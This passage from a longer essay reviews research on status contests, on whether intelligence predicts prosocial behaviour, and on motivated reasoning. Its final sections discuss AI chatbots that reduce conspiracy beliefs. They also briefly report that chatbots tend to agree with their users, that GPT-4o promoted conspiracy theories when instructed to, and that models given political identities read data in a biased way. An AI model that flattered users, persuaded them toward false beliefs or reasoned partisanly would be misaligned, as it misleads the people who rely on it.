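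The American economist Robert Frank uses a thought experiment to show that some goods are more positional than others. He asks whether people would rather live in a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet, or in a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most choose the smaller house, but that most would rather have four weeks' holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one. Frank concludes that people spend too much on things that others compare, such as houses, and too little on things like free time, much as rival countries buy weapons that leave neither safer. He proposes a steeply progressive tax on consumption, which would reduce everyone's spending and leave their ranking about the same.

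A simplified contest shows why getting richer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose n people compete for one honour, which is worth V dollars to each of them, and a competitor's chance of winning equals her share of everything they spend on the contest. If she spends x and the others spend y in total, she can expect to gain

Vx/(x + y) − x.

She will keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to her expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If all n competitors reason the same way, each spends V(n − 1)/n². With 100 competitors and an honour worth $1 million, that is $9,900 each, or $990,000 altogether, which is almost the full value of the honour. If AI makes them all so rich that the honour is worth $10 million to each of them, they will spend $99,000 each, and everyone's chance of winning will still be 1 in 100.

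Some of Barnett's readers worried about this. One argued that even if 99% of people found better things to do, the rest might put ever more of their wealth into rivalry, because few other activities could usefully absorb unlimited wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly imagine someone who wants to own more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Two such people could use up any amount of resources.

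How much harm competition for status does depends on what people have to spend money on to win it. A contest to own the longest yacht diverts labour and materials into yachts that nobody would otherwise want, whereas a contest to pay for the most hospital beds benefits patients, even if the donors remain just as vain.

### Many separate hierarchies

Vlad Tarko's *Polycentric status contests* (2026) starts from Hirsch and Frank's worry that zero-sum contests become more prominent as societies get richer, but is more hopeful. Tarko models how suppliers respond when the prices of positional goods change, and argues that markets tend to split the worst contests into competing hierarchies, eliminate some positional goods, and turn the most damaging competitions for status into more beneficial ones for prestige. For example, if one club is the only place where important people meet, its members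 can charge a high price for entry, which gives others a reason to open rival clubs unless the law prevents them. Tarko thinks governments often protect a single hierarchy instead.

Many people already look for smaller contests. Gwern's essay *The Melancholy of Subculture Society* describes fans who give up on ordinary society and devote themselves to a subculture, because status is easier to gain in a smaller group. One of Barnett's readers noted that people can also feel like winners by beating AI opponents in video games, so no human has to lose. Gawdat goes much further, suggesting that people living on a basic income could put on headsets night after night and build as many businesses as they liked in virtual worlds. He considers this humane as long as nobody forces them.

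Splitting a hierarchy into smaller ones does little to increase the number of people who rank high. If 10,000 people in a single ranking divide into 100 groups of 100, there will be 100 champions instead of one, but only a tenth of the people will be in the top tenth of their group, and half will still be in the bottom half. Many more people can rank high only if each belongs to several hierarchies and cares most about the ones where they do well. Someone who takes part in ten unrelated activities has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being in the top tenth in at least one. With twenty activities, the chance rises to 88%. AI could help by giving people time to try more activities.

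However, talents are related. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the same people would often come near the top, and everyone else's real chances would be lower. People also rank the hierarchies themselves. The best player of an obscure card game may be admired at the club but get no credit for it at a family dinner. Gwern describes someone who tries to belong to both worlds, loses the respect of ordinary people because of his hobby, and has too little time to achieve much in it.

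Some competitions cannot be split into smaller ones. A country has one government, and whoever controls it has power over people who never competed for it. The same could be true of whoever controls the most powerful AI systems. Success in another field, such as gardening, will probably not console a defeated candidate who wanted to govern.

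## Whether more intelligent people behave less selfishly

If Singer is right that reasoning widens people's concern for others, more intelligent people should give up more for strangers, even when they get nothing in return. If Hume is right, they should mainly be better at getting what they want, and should cooperate more when it benefits them. The best evidence on how test scores relate to everyday conduct comes from *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025), which used official Swedish records on 1.2 million people, nearly all of them men.

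### The Swedish registers

Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service at 18 or 19. Those who enlisted between 1969 and 1997 took a test of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and had reason to try hard because high scores led to more attractive posts. The army recorded the results on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 means an IQ of about 100 and 9 means above 126.

Decades later, Elinder and Erixson looked up three facts about the same men. Tax records showed whether a man had made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. Electoral rolls showed whether he had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, in which fewer than half of Swedish voters took part. The vehicle register showed whether anyone in his household had owned a car that could run on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007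 and 2015.

More intelligent men did all three more often. For each additional 15 IQ points (one standard deviation), Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives increases of 40% for donating, 31% for voting and 14% for owning an eco-friendly car. These percentages are relative to the share of men who did each thing, so a large increase can mean few additional men if the behavior is rare. Only about 17% of the men donated, so a 40% increase means about seven more donors per hundred men, regardless of how much each gave. The table uses an earlier version of the article with slightly different figures, and the percentages in its last two columns are also relative increases.

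| | Share of all men | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase | Relative increase between twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated | about 17% | 7.1 | 41% | 26% |
| Voted | about 43% | 12.8 | 30% | 11% |
| Had an eco-friendly car | about 12% | 1.7 | 14% | 13% |

Men with the highest score were more than five times as likely to donate as men with the lowest. But few men had either score, and test scores account for only about 4% of the variation in who donated, 7% in who voted and well under 1% in who had an eco-friendly car. Among some 3,000 women who had volunteered for service, those with higher scores also donated and voted more, but they were not clearly more likely to have an eco-friendly car.

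A man with a high score probably also had better-educated parents, who may have taught him to give and vote. To allow for this, Elinder and Erixson compared nearly 6,000 pairs of twin brothers. Suppose a standard deviation of intelligence raises a man's chance of donating by β, and everything the twins share, such as their parents and school, adds d. Leaving out chance, a twin who scored C₁ donates with probability βC₁ + d, and his brother with probability βC₂ + d. The difference between these probabilities is β(C₁ − C₂), which doesn't depend on d. The method needs twins with different scores, and about 70% of the pairs had them. Elinder and Erixson also allowed for differences in personality, using an army psychologist's assessment of traits such as persistence and emotional stability.

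The twin with the higher score was still more likely to donate and vote, but the differences were much smaller. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that background explains about half of the original link, and that the result for cars was no longer statistically significant in the published version. Comparing twins does not remove every other difference between brothers. The study pools identical twins with non-identical twins, who share only about half the genes that vary between people. One brother may also have had a serious illness or an inspiring teacher that affected both his test score and his later conduct.

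The link between intelligence and the three behaviours hardly changed when Elinder and Erixson accounted for income, so intelligent men do not seem to have donated more merely because they could afford to. Education explained part of the link in the published version, but most of it remained.

### What donations, votes and cars reveal

None of the three behaviours requires much sacrifice. Most Swedes can easily spare $20 in four years, though Elinder and Erixson found similar results with other measures of giving, including the amount. Some of the giving may be habit. Many donors gave exactly 2,400 kronor a year, probably through a monthly payment of 200 kronor that needs no further thought once it is set up. The tax records also leave out coins in collecting tins, anonymous gifts and help for neighbours. If less intelligent men are generous mainly in these ways, the study exaggerates the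 difference.

Reputation is a less likely explanation for donations, because other people rarely see a bank transfer. An eco-friendly car is easier to show off, and it could also save its owner money. Sweden paid private buyers of these cars 10,000 kronor for part of the period, and Stockholm long exempted many of them from its congestion charge. A purely selfish driver who worked out the savings might therefore have bought one.

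Voting takes time and a single vote almost never decides an election, so economists often treat it as a contribution to a public good. But people can vote for what benefits themselves. Mollerstrom and Seim (2014), in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, matched Swedish men's enlistment scores to their views on what share of income the state should redistribute, from 0 to 100%. Men who scored one standard deviation higher wanted 5 percentage points less redistribution, the same effect as earning $35,000 more a year. They may have believed that high taxes make everyone poorer, or just expected to pay more tax. Either way, intelligent men's higher turnout is weak evidence of how much they care about people with less money.

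*Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, Elinder's final report on a project funded in 2019, describes a related study of COVID-19 vaccination that suggests another explanation. More intelligent people were more likely to be vaccinated and did it sooner, even compared with their own twin brothers. But the difference almost disappeared when people were sent an appointment instead of having to book one. If the less intelligent had cared less about infecting others, or distrusted the vaccine more, many would presumably have ignored the appointment. Most seem to have been willing to go but slower to arrange it. The same could be true of voting in an election that many Swedes found dull, or of signing up with a charity. Intelligence would then help people act on good intentions that less intelligent people share, as Hume's view predicts.

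There is also one piece of evidence that motives differ. In a survey of 581 of the enlisted men, those one standard deviation higher in intelligence rated themselves, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. That is a small difference, and people do not always describe themselves accurately. Elinder and Erixson could not check whether the men who called themselves altruistic also donated more, because their agreement with the respondents did not allow it.

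### Games played once

Laboratory games that strangers play only once give a cleaner test of motives, but the results are mixed. Elinder and Erixson list nine earlier studies of intelligence in such games, including dictator and public goods games. More intelligent players were less generous in four, more generous in three, and neither more nor less generous in two. In one of the four studies where they were less generous, they defected more often in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

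Some of the disagreement may come from players who misread the rules and gave by mistake, which makes more intelligent players look less generous by comparison. Generosity can also have a selfish explanation. Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte, who found a positive link between intelligence and generosity, argued that intelligent people can more easily earn back what they give away, so they lose relatively little by giving to advertise their ability.

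Bicchieri and Chavez used the ultimatum game, in which one player can reject the other's offer. Sandewall (2009), in *Preferences and skills*, studied 895 people who played it and found that intelligence had no effect on their offers and only a small effect on their responses. A generous offer in this game isn't clear evidence of unselfishness, since a selfish player may make one for fear of rejection.

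The most encouraging result for Singer comes from a trust game run by Stephen Burks and colleagues. One player could send money to another, who could then send some back. More intelligent people sent more. As second players, they also returned more than others did if they had received a lot, but less if they had received little. The game then ended, so returning money could not earn them anything later. They evidently wanted to repay trust, but also to punish people who hadn't trusted them, which falls short of counting everyone's interests equally.

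### Games played repeatedly

Intelligence makes a larger and clearer difference when people meet again. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students at the University of Warwick an intelligence test and invited them back two days later to play a prisoner's dilemma for money. The researchers put students with higher scores in one session and students with lower scores in another, without telling them why. Two players who both cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who both defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another. Otherwise, everyone got a new partner.

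Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. As they gained experience, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the more intelligent group and stayed around 40% in the other. To test whether this was because intelligent people are nicer, the researchers repeated the experiment with only a 50% chance of another round. This time cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session.

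The table shows why the change mattered. It gives a player's expected total from each game if he cooperates until his partner defects and if he defects from the start.

| | 75% chance of another round: cooperate | 75%: defect | 50% chance of another round: cooperate | 50%: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates until betrayed | 192 | 125 | 96 | 75 |
| Partner always defects | 87 | 100 | 37 | 50 |

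Trying to cooperate with someone who always defects loses a player 13 points in either version. Finding a cooperative partner gains 67 points when the game is likely to go on, but only 21 when it may well end soon. A player who cares only about points should therefore try cooperating if he thinks at least about 16% of partners will cooperate too in the longer game, or about 38% in the shorter one. The more intelligent students cooperated much more in the longer game, where cooperating was the better choice. After the experiment, the researchers also asked students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The two groups gave similar answers.

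So the more intelligent students behaved better without apparently having better motives, much like the far-sighted egoist described earlier. But the less intelligent students often seemed to see that cooperation was better in the long run too, and still defected after a round in which both players had cooperated. They gained two points immediately but lost far more when their partner stopped cooperating. Proto and colleagues compare this to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but forget to apply it. As a check, they had other students play a "stag hunt", a game in which nobody can gain by letting down a partner who cooperates. In that game, both the more and the less intelligent groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so.

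The less intelligent students also benefited from playing with the more intelligent ones. Their cooperation rate was about 14% lower when they played among themselves than in mixed sessions, which lowered their earnings by about 3.5 points a round. In the mixed sessions, the two groups' earnings converged over time, so the more intelligent students do not seem to have profited by exploiting their partners. Older experiments fit the same pattern. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas at American colleges, in which cooperation was 5 to 8% higher for every 100 points on a college's average entrance test score.

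These gains depend on what people expect of each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation fell. More intelligent players trusted a partner less if they knew the partner had a lower score. In another game, where both players wanted to agree but each preferred a different outcome, the more intelligent players tried to force their own. These results are less reassuring than those from the mixed sessions at Warwick, where nobody knew anyone else's score.

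Experience outside the laboratory matters too. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit* describes a study in which Dawson found that intelligent people are more likely to say that others can be trusted, but that the link is only about half as strong among people who had a disadvantaged childhood. Perhaps intelligent people from such backgrounds learned just as much from experience but had met more people who let them down, and so had good reason to be wary.

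### Manipulators and moral values

If intelligence made people care more about others, people who care unusually little should tend to be less intelligent. Psychologists group three personality traits that involve such a lack of care as the "dark triad": narcissism (feeling superior and wanting admiration), Machiavellianism (manipulating others to get what one wants) and psychopathy (lacking remorse and empathy). *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found hardly any link between these traits and intelligence. The correlation with psychopathy was about −0.08, so intelligence accounts for less than 1% of the differences in psychopathy. The correlations with Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero, though each is based on no more than 15 samples.

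Even the small correlation with psychopathy may have little to do with caring. It came mainly from the impulsive and criminal side of the trait, while superficial charm and a tendency to manipulate people were unrelated to intelligence. Much of the research also took place in prisons, where psychopaths clever enough to avoid being caught are underrepresented. But when the meta-analysis pooled the original data from seven studies, the correlation was −0.32, so the true correlation may be stronger than the average.

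People with psychopathic traits are no more intelligent than anyone else, which counts against the popular image of the brilliant psychopath. They also generally reason about as well as other people, though some may have specific difficulties with emotion. This counts against the idea, which McCluskey attributes to Sumner, that psychopaths don't care about others because their thinking is deficient. Since nearly every level of intelligence occurs with nearly every level of callousness, some people will be both highly intelligent and highly callous. The meta-analysis does not cover how much harm they do compared with callous people of average intelligence.

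Studies of moral values are less flattering to intelligent people than the Swedish registers are. *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports on 1,320 people in Britain who took intelligence tests and answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these, care and equality, protect individuals. The other four, classified in the questionnaire as holding groups together, are loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they deserve). More intelligent people endorsed all six less strongly, even care and equality, which one might expect them to endorse more. On a scale from −1 to 1, the link with intelligence was −0.19 for care and equality and −0.24 for the other four, and a second, preregistered study found almost the same figures.

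Zakharin and Bates think analytical people may be less inclined to take their moral intuitions at face value (Dolan, 2025, *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*). That need not make them more selfish. Someone can doubt that purity matters, or refuse to agree strongly with a sweeping statement about equality, and still give generously. Intelligent people may also just be more reluctant to agree strongly with any questionnaire statement. Some such explanation seems likely, because more intelligent men in the Swedish survey rated themselves as more altruistic. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, a PsyPost report, describes another study in which more intelligent people valued others' welfare slightly more. Since the studies found small links in both directions, we can probably infer very little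 about a person's moral values from their test score.

Intelligence also doesn't seem to push people towards the impartial calculation that Singer favours. *Bright mind, moral mind* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of how people respond to dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. More intelligent participants were no more likely to approve of the sacrifice. But willingness to sacrifice a stranger is a poor measure of concern for strangers, since a callous person might approve as readily as a utilitarian.

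### Whether moral education helps

General intelligence may matter less for how people behave than learning to think about morality. Professors of ethics are a good test case because they are presumably about as intelligent as other professors but have spent far more time on moral arguments. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors in the United States, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked the professors for their views on eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and answering students' emails, and how they themselves behaved. For some of these matters, the researchers could check the answers against what the professors had done.

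Ethicists had stricter views on some issues but did not behave clearly better on any of them. For example, about 60% of ethicists thought that regularly eating mammals was wrong, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of ethicists said they had eaten meat from a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors outside philosophy, differences small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists were also not consistently better at following their own principles. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel 2011) reports that their conduct matched their opinions better than other professors' did on voting, but worse on charity.

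Other evidence comes from observed behavior rather than what professors say about themselves. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Role of the Philosopher* reports that when a philosophy association relied on people's honesty to collect conference fees, ethicists were no more likely to pay than other philosophers. The offer of a $10 donation to charity made other philosophers more likely to complete a survey, but not ethicists. Ethics books also went missing from libraries more often than other philosophy books. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* reports that, among copies that were off the shelf, 8.5% of the ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7% of the others. Students may have taken many of these, so the missing books are weaker evidence about professors than the unpaid fees.

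Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was meat, which the ethicists condemned more and said they ate less. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) reports that Schwitzgebel finds the overall result upsetting. He calls arguing for vegetarianism and then ordering a burger "cheeseburger ethics".

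These surveys cannot rule out that studying ethics helps. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to the subject, and would behave worse without it. Any educated adult has also already thought about most of the issues, so an extra decade of reading may add little. But if moral reasoning strongly affected conduct, the effect ought to be visible in people who do it for a living.

Teaching whole populations to be good citizens seems difficult too. In the 1950s and 1960s, Sweden introduced a longer compulsory school with more civic education, intending to produce generous, tolerant and socially engaged adults. Municipalities changed over at different times, so researchers could compare pupils of the same age from the old and new schools. Elinder reports that pupils from the new schools were no more tolerant later in life, and no more likely to give to charity, donate blood or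 vote.

That seems to conflict with the finding that education explains part of the link between intelligence and prosocial behaviour. But people who choose to study longer may already differ from those who don't, whereas the reform affected everyone in a municipality, whether they liked school or not. *Learning to give*, a study of siblings in Wisconsin, likewise found that both genes and family background contribute to the link between education and prosocial behaviour. University may also change people in ways that an extra year or two of compulsory school does not.

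More specific teaching has changed behavior in at least one study. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students into two groups. One read and discussed an argument against eating meat, and the other did the same with an argument about charity. The researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The effect on opinion was larger, with 43% of the first group saying that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, compared with 29% of the second. Singer could reasonably take his study as evidence that arguments change what people do. But the students could also watch a video on their topic, so some may have bought less meat because they felt sorry for the animals, as Hume would have explained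 it.

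## Whether intelligence protects against motivated reasoning

An argument against eating meat can change what students buy only if they judge it fairly, which is harder for those who like meat. More intelligent people are better at spotting bad arguments, but they may not look as hard for flaws in arguments that suit them. The best-known test of this, by Yale law professor Dan Kahan, concerns politics, where people often want one side to be right.

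### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, which means skill with numbers and the habit of checking one's first impression of them. Each person then read about an invented experiment. In one version, researchers had given a new skin cream to some patients with a rash and left others untreated, with these results:

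| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the last column. They had to compare proportions, because many more patients used the cream than went without it. Of the 298 patients who used it, 223 improved (about 75%), compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (about 84%), so patients did better without the cream. The counts alone make the cream seem to work, because 223 is about three times the 75 users who didn't improve and more than twice the 107 non-users who did. Even in the more numerate half of the sample, only 48% of those who saw a skin-cream table answered correctly, compared with 75% in roughly the top tenth.

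Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of those without one and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without, so the ban looks helpful. At first glance, though, it looks harmful, as many conservatives would expect. A liberal who dislikes that first impression has a reason to calculate the percentages. For other participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, so that the first impression favoured the ban and the percentages counted against it. The same liberal might then accept the first impression without calculating further.

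The more numerate participants seem to have done this. The table compares a person who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with one who answered three correctly. It gives Kahan and colleagues' estimates, in percentage points, of how much more likely the higher scorer was to read the gun table correctly.

| | Correct reading suits their side | Correct reading suits the other side |
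|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

The gains in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the data favoured their side than when it didn't. Among more numerate people, the gap was 45 points. That is 20 points larger, but the margin of error on the increase was 16 points, so the true increase could have been quite small.

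Kahan and colleagues think people reason this way to protect their place in a group. One person's opinion about handguns has practically no effect on crime, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion the group rejects. So each person benefits from believing what the group believes, although everyone is worse off when voters can't agree on what works, much as in the public goods game. Clever people have the same incentive and are better able to act on it.

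However, numerate people did not read the tables worse than others in any version. They read them better when the correct answer suited them and about as badly as others when it didn't. The parties' answers diverged because numeracy helped only in the first case. This finding is less sinister than the popular summary, that clever people are better at fooling themselves.

### Attempts to repeat the result

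Most teams that tried to repeat this finding could not. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a large replication and fixed their analysis in advance. The 2023 paper counts their result as mixed, but other researchers describe it as a failure.

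Kahan and a co-author objected that some of these studies used small, unrepresentative samples. A guest post on his website, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), also objected that an early failed replication by Ballarini and Sloman gave each person several problems in a row, while Kahan had given each person one. This objection is reasonable, since someone who has worked through a few such tables may spot the trick.

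Stagnaro and colleagues tried to meet the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original authors had agreed that it was representative enough. They kept the numbers from the original table but assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. But more numerate people read it better by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the pattern was the reverse of the original finding, with a gap of 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 in the more numerate half, although the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

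Two other studies make the evidence less clear. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 American adults online. They found Kahan's pattern when they sorted people by their existing views on gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. Accuracy in their study was about 50%, no better than guessing between the two answers, so the results may be weak evidence about careful reasoning.

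The claim that able people favour their own side more than others do has therefore not held up well. In the largest of these tests, able people were more accurate but favoured their own side about as much as everyone else, which suggests that intelligence does not make people impartial either.

### A wish or a reasonable expectation

Yu and Opfer's result raises the question of whether these people were engaging in motivated reasoning. Suppose a liberal is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime, and a conservative is only 10% sure. They read a study that says bans don't reduce it, and both think such studies get the answer right three times out of four. By the rules of probability, the liberal's odds should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which makes her 75% sure. The conservative's should fall from 1:9 to 1:27, which makes him less than 4% sure. They still disagree, but each has adjusted their belief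 by the correct amount.

Kahan's participants only had to report what the table showed, so their opinions about guns should not have affected the answer. Yet even in a task like this, it can be sensible to use expectations to check for mistakes. A nurse who calculates a dose ten times larger than usual will redo the sum, but she may miss a wrong answer that looks normal. This difference in scrutiny is not wishful thinking. Kahan's data suggest that expectations mattered. An average participant was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that bans increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to fail.

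Stagnaro and colleagues asked people beforehand what they believed about the policy. Adjusting for these beliefs reduced the advantage of an answer that suited one's side only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, which suggests that loyalty matters too. But a single question measures a belief roughly, and some of the 8.1 points may reflect prior beliefs it missed. The adjustment can also hide wishful thinking, because people may have formed those beliefs by trusting convenient evidence for years.

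A better method is to give people different interests at random, as Schwardmann and van der Weele did when they tested self-deception. Konow's letter-folding experiment avoids the problem in another way, because the dividers had no earlier knowledge about what letter-folders deserve. So the evidence for self-serving beliefs is in one way cleaner when the subject is money than when it is politics. But neither experiment set out to show whether cleverer people are more prone to self-serving beliefs.

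### Favouring one's own side

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have studied whether intelligence protects against myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's own opinions or interests. In one experiment (2008), they told American students about a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford Explorer. Students with higher scores on a college entrance test were just as inconsistent as those with lower scores.

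This is close to the test that Singer's hunter faces, since a principle that applies to German cars should also apply to American ones. The students couldn't notice the inconsistency because each saw only one of the two questions. More intelligent people do somewhat better in studies where researchers tell them to set their own views aside. They also do better at many other tasks, such as judging whether a plainly false conclusion follows from its premises. Stanovich's explanation is that intelligence tests measure how well people solve a problem once they know they have one, and people who are reasoning in their own favour usually don't know they are doing it.

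In another pair of experiments, reported in *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), Stanovich and West asked more than 1,400 university students to evaluate factual claims related to their own lives, including how much they drank, whether they smoked and how religious they were. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Across eight comparisons, there was very little sign that more intelligent students were less biased. University students vary less in intelligence than the whole population, which makes a link harder to detect, but a strong link should still have appeared in at least one comparison.

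People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several common reasoning errors to students and asked how prone they and other students were to each. Students generally rated themselves less prone, and more intelligent students had, if anything, a larger blind spot. They may have been partly right, since intelligent people do make some of these errors less often. But students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. A justified reputation for clear thinking could be a handicap for someone making excuses, because it gives her a good reason to trust her first conclusion.

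### Political beliefs and selfish excuses

Of these findings, the one about smokers is closest to an excuse for selfishness, because a smoker who accepts the evidence has to go outside or admit that he is harming his family. Greater intelligence apparently doesn't make smokers much more willing to accept it. But smokers may also have read different things about smoking, so this study can't fully separate what they want to believe from what they already expect either.

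More direct evidence is scarce. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) also measured the Dark Factor of Personality, a general tendency to pursue one's own gain at others' expense and to hold beliefs that justify it. In its first experiment, people tended to read invented climate studies in line with their attitudes, but those who scored high on the Dark Factor did so no more than others. More numerate people treated two opposing studies more evenly, but it was unclear whether they were also less inclined to favour their own attitude. The result might be different if participants' own money were at stake, since a selfish person gains nothing by misreading a table about the climate.

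Political beliefs and selfish excuses differ in at least two ways. Partisans mostly discuss politics with people who agree with them, whereas someone who takes more than his share often has to justify it to whoever got less. That should make selfish excuses harder to keep up, if those people can object. But selfish excuses can also be harder to disprove. The gun table has a correct answer, as does the card puzzle that groups solved, but no calculation would have proved Konow's dividers wrong. A clever person might exploit the lack of a correct answer. I know of no experiment that settles which difference matters more.

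### Whether AI can supply the missing check

If people reason badly when nobody challenges them, as Mercier and Sperber argue, an AI system could challenge them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a version of this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change their minds. Belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Many researchers had thought that people believed conspiracy theories for reasons that evidence couldn't affect.

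The same three researchers then tried to find out why it worked. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report two experiments with 2,193 Americans, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the second, they used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added a comparison group that chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The average falls in belief were:

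| Conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard | 14.6 |
| One written message, no conversation | 11.8 |
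| Unrelated chat | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI turned to stories and sympathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks, and had little effect. The experiments could detect only large differences, so friendliness or back-and-forth discussion may still help a little. People who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, but people with little trust in it also changed theirs. People whose friends and family mostly believed the theory changed their minds too, which counts against the idea that people will protect their group's beliefs against any evidence. Education made no clear difference, and neither experiment measured intelligence.

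Other studies from 2025 suggest the same thing. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment by Boissin and others in which the conversations worked about as well when people believed they were talking to a human expert. They also cite work by Lin and others on elections in Canada and Poland, where AI canvassers were much less persuasive without factual claims.

Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In early 2026, Costello and another group of colleagues reported experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o raised belief in the theory when told to argue for it about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. An AI adviser could therefore strengthen a convenient belief as easily as correct it, depending on its instructions.

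An honest AI would be most useful against selfish excuses that depend on a fact. A landlord who tells himself that mould never made anyone ill could learn otherwise from a single message. If he says instead that unhappy tenants are free to move out, the dispute is about what he owes them, and facts about mould won't settle it. Hume would add that even a landlord who accepts that mould causes illness will call a builder only if he cares about his tenants or fears a lawsuit. The conspiracy believers changed an opinion, but they weren't asked to pay for anything, as the landlord would be.

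The landlord also has to start the conversation. Costello's participants had signed up for a paid study, and the researchers chose an AI that would disagree with them. The landlord may never ask about mould, like the choosers who didn't click the button, or he may describe the flat in a way that gets the answer he wants. Many chatbots would make this easy, because they tend to agree with their users.

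### Motivated reasoning in AI models

An AI system can check people's reasoning only if its own is reasonably sound. Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to adopt identities, such as Democrat or Republican, and then gave them tasks from studies of people, including Kahan's gun table. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited that identity. Telling the models to avoid bias mostly didn't help. Models don't risk losing friends by disagreeing with their party, so they were probably imitating the partisans in their training data. Still, a user who asks a model for advice from "a fellow conservative" may get biased reasoning as well as a conservative tone.

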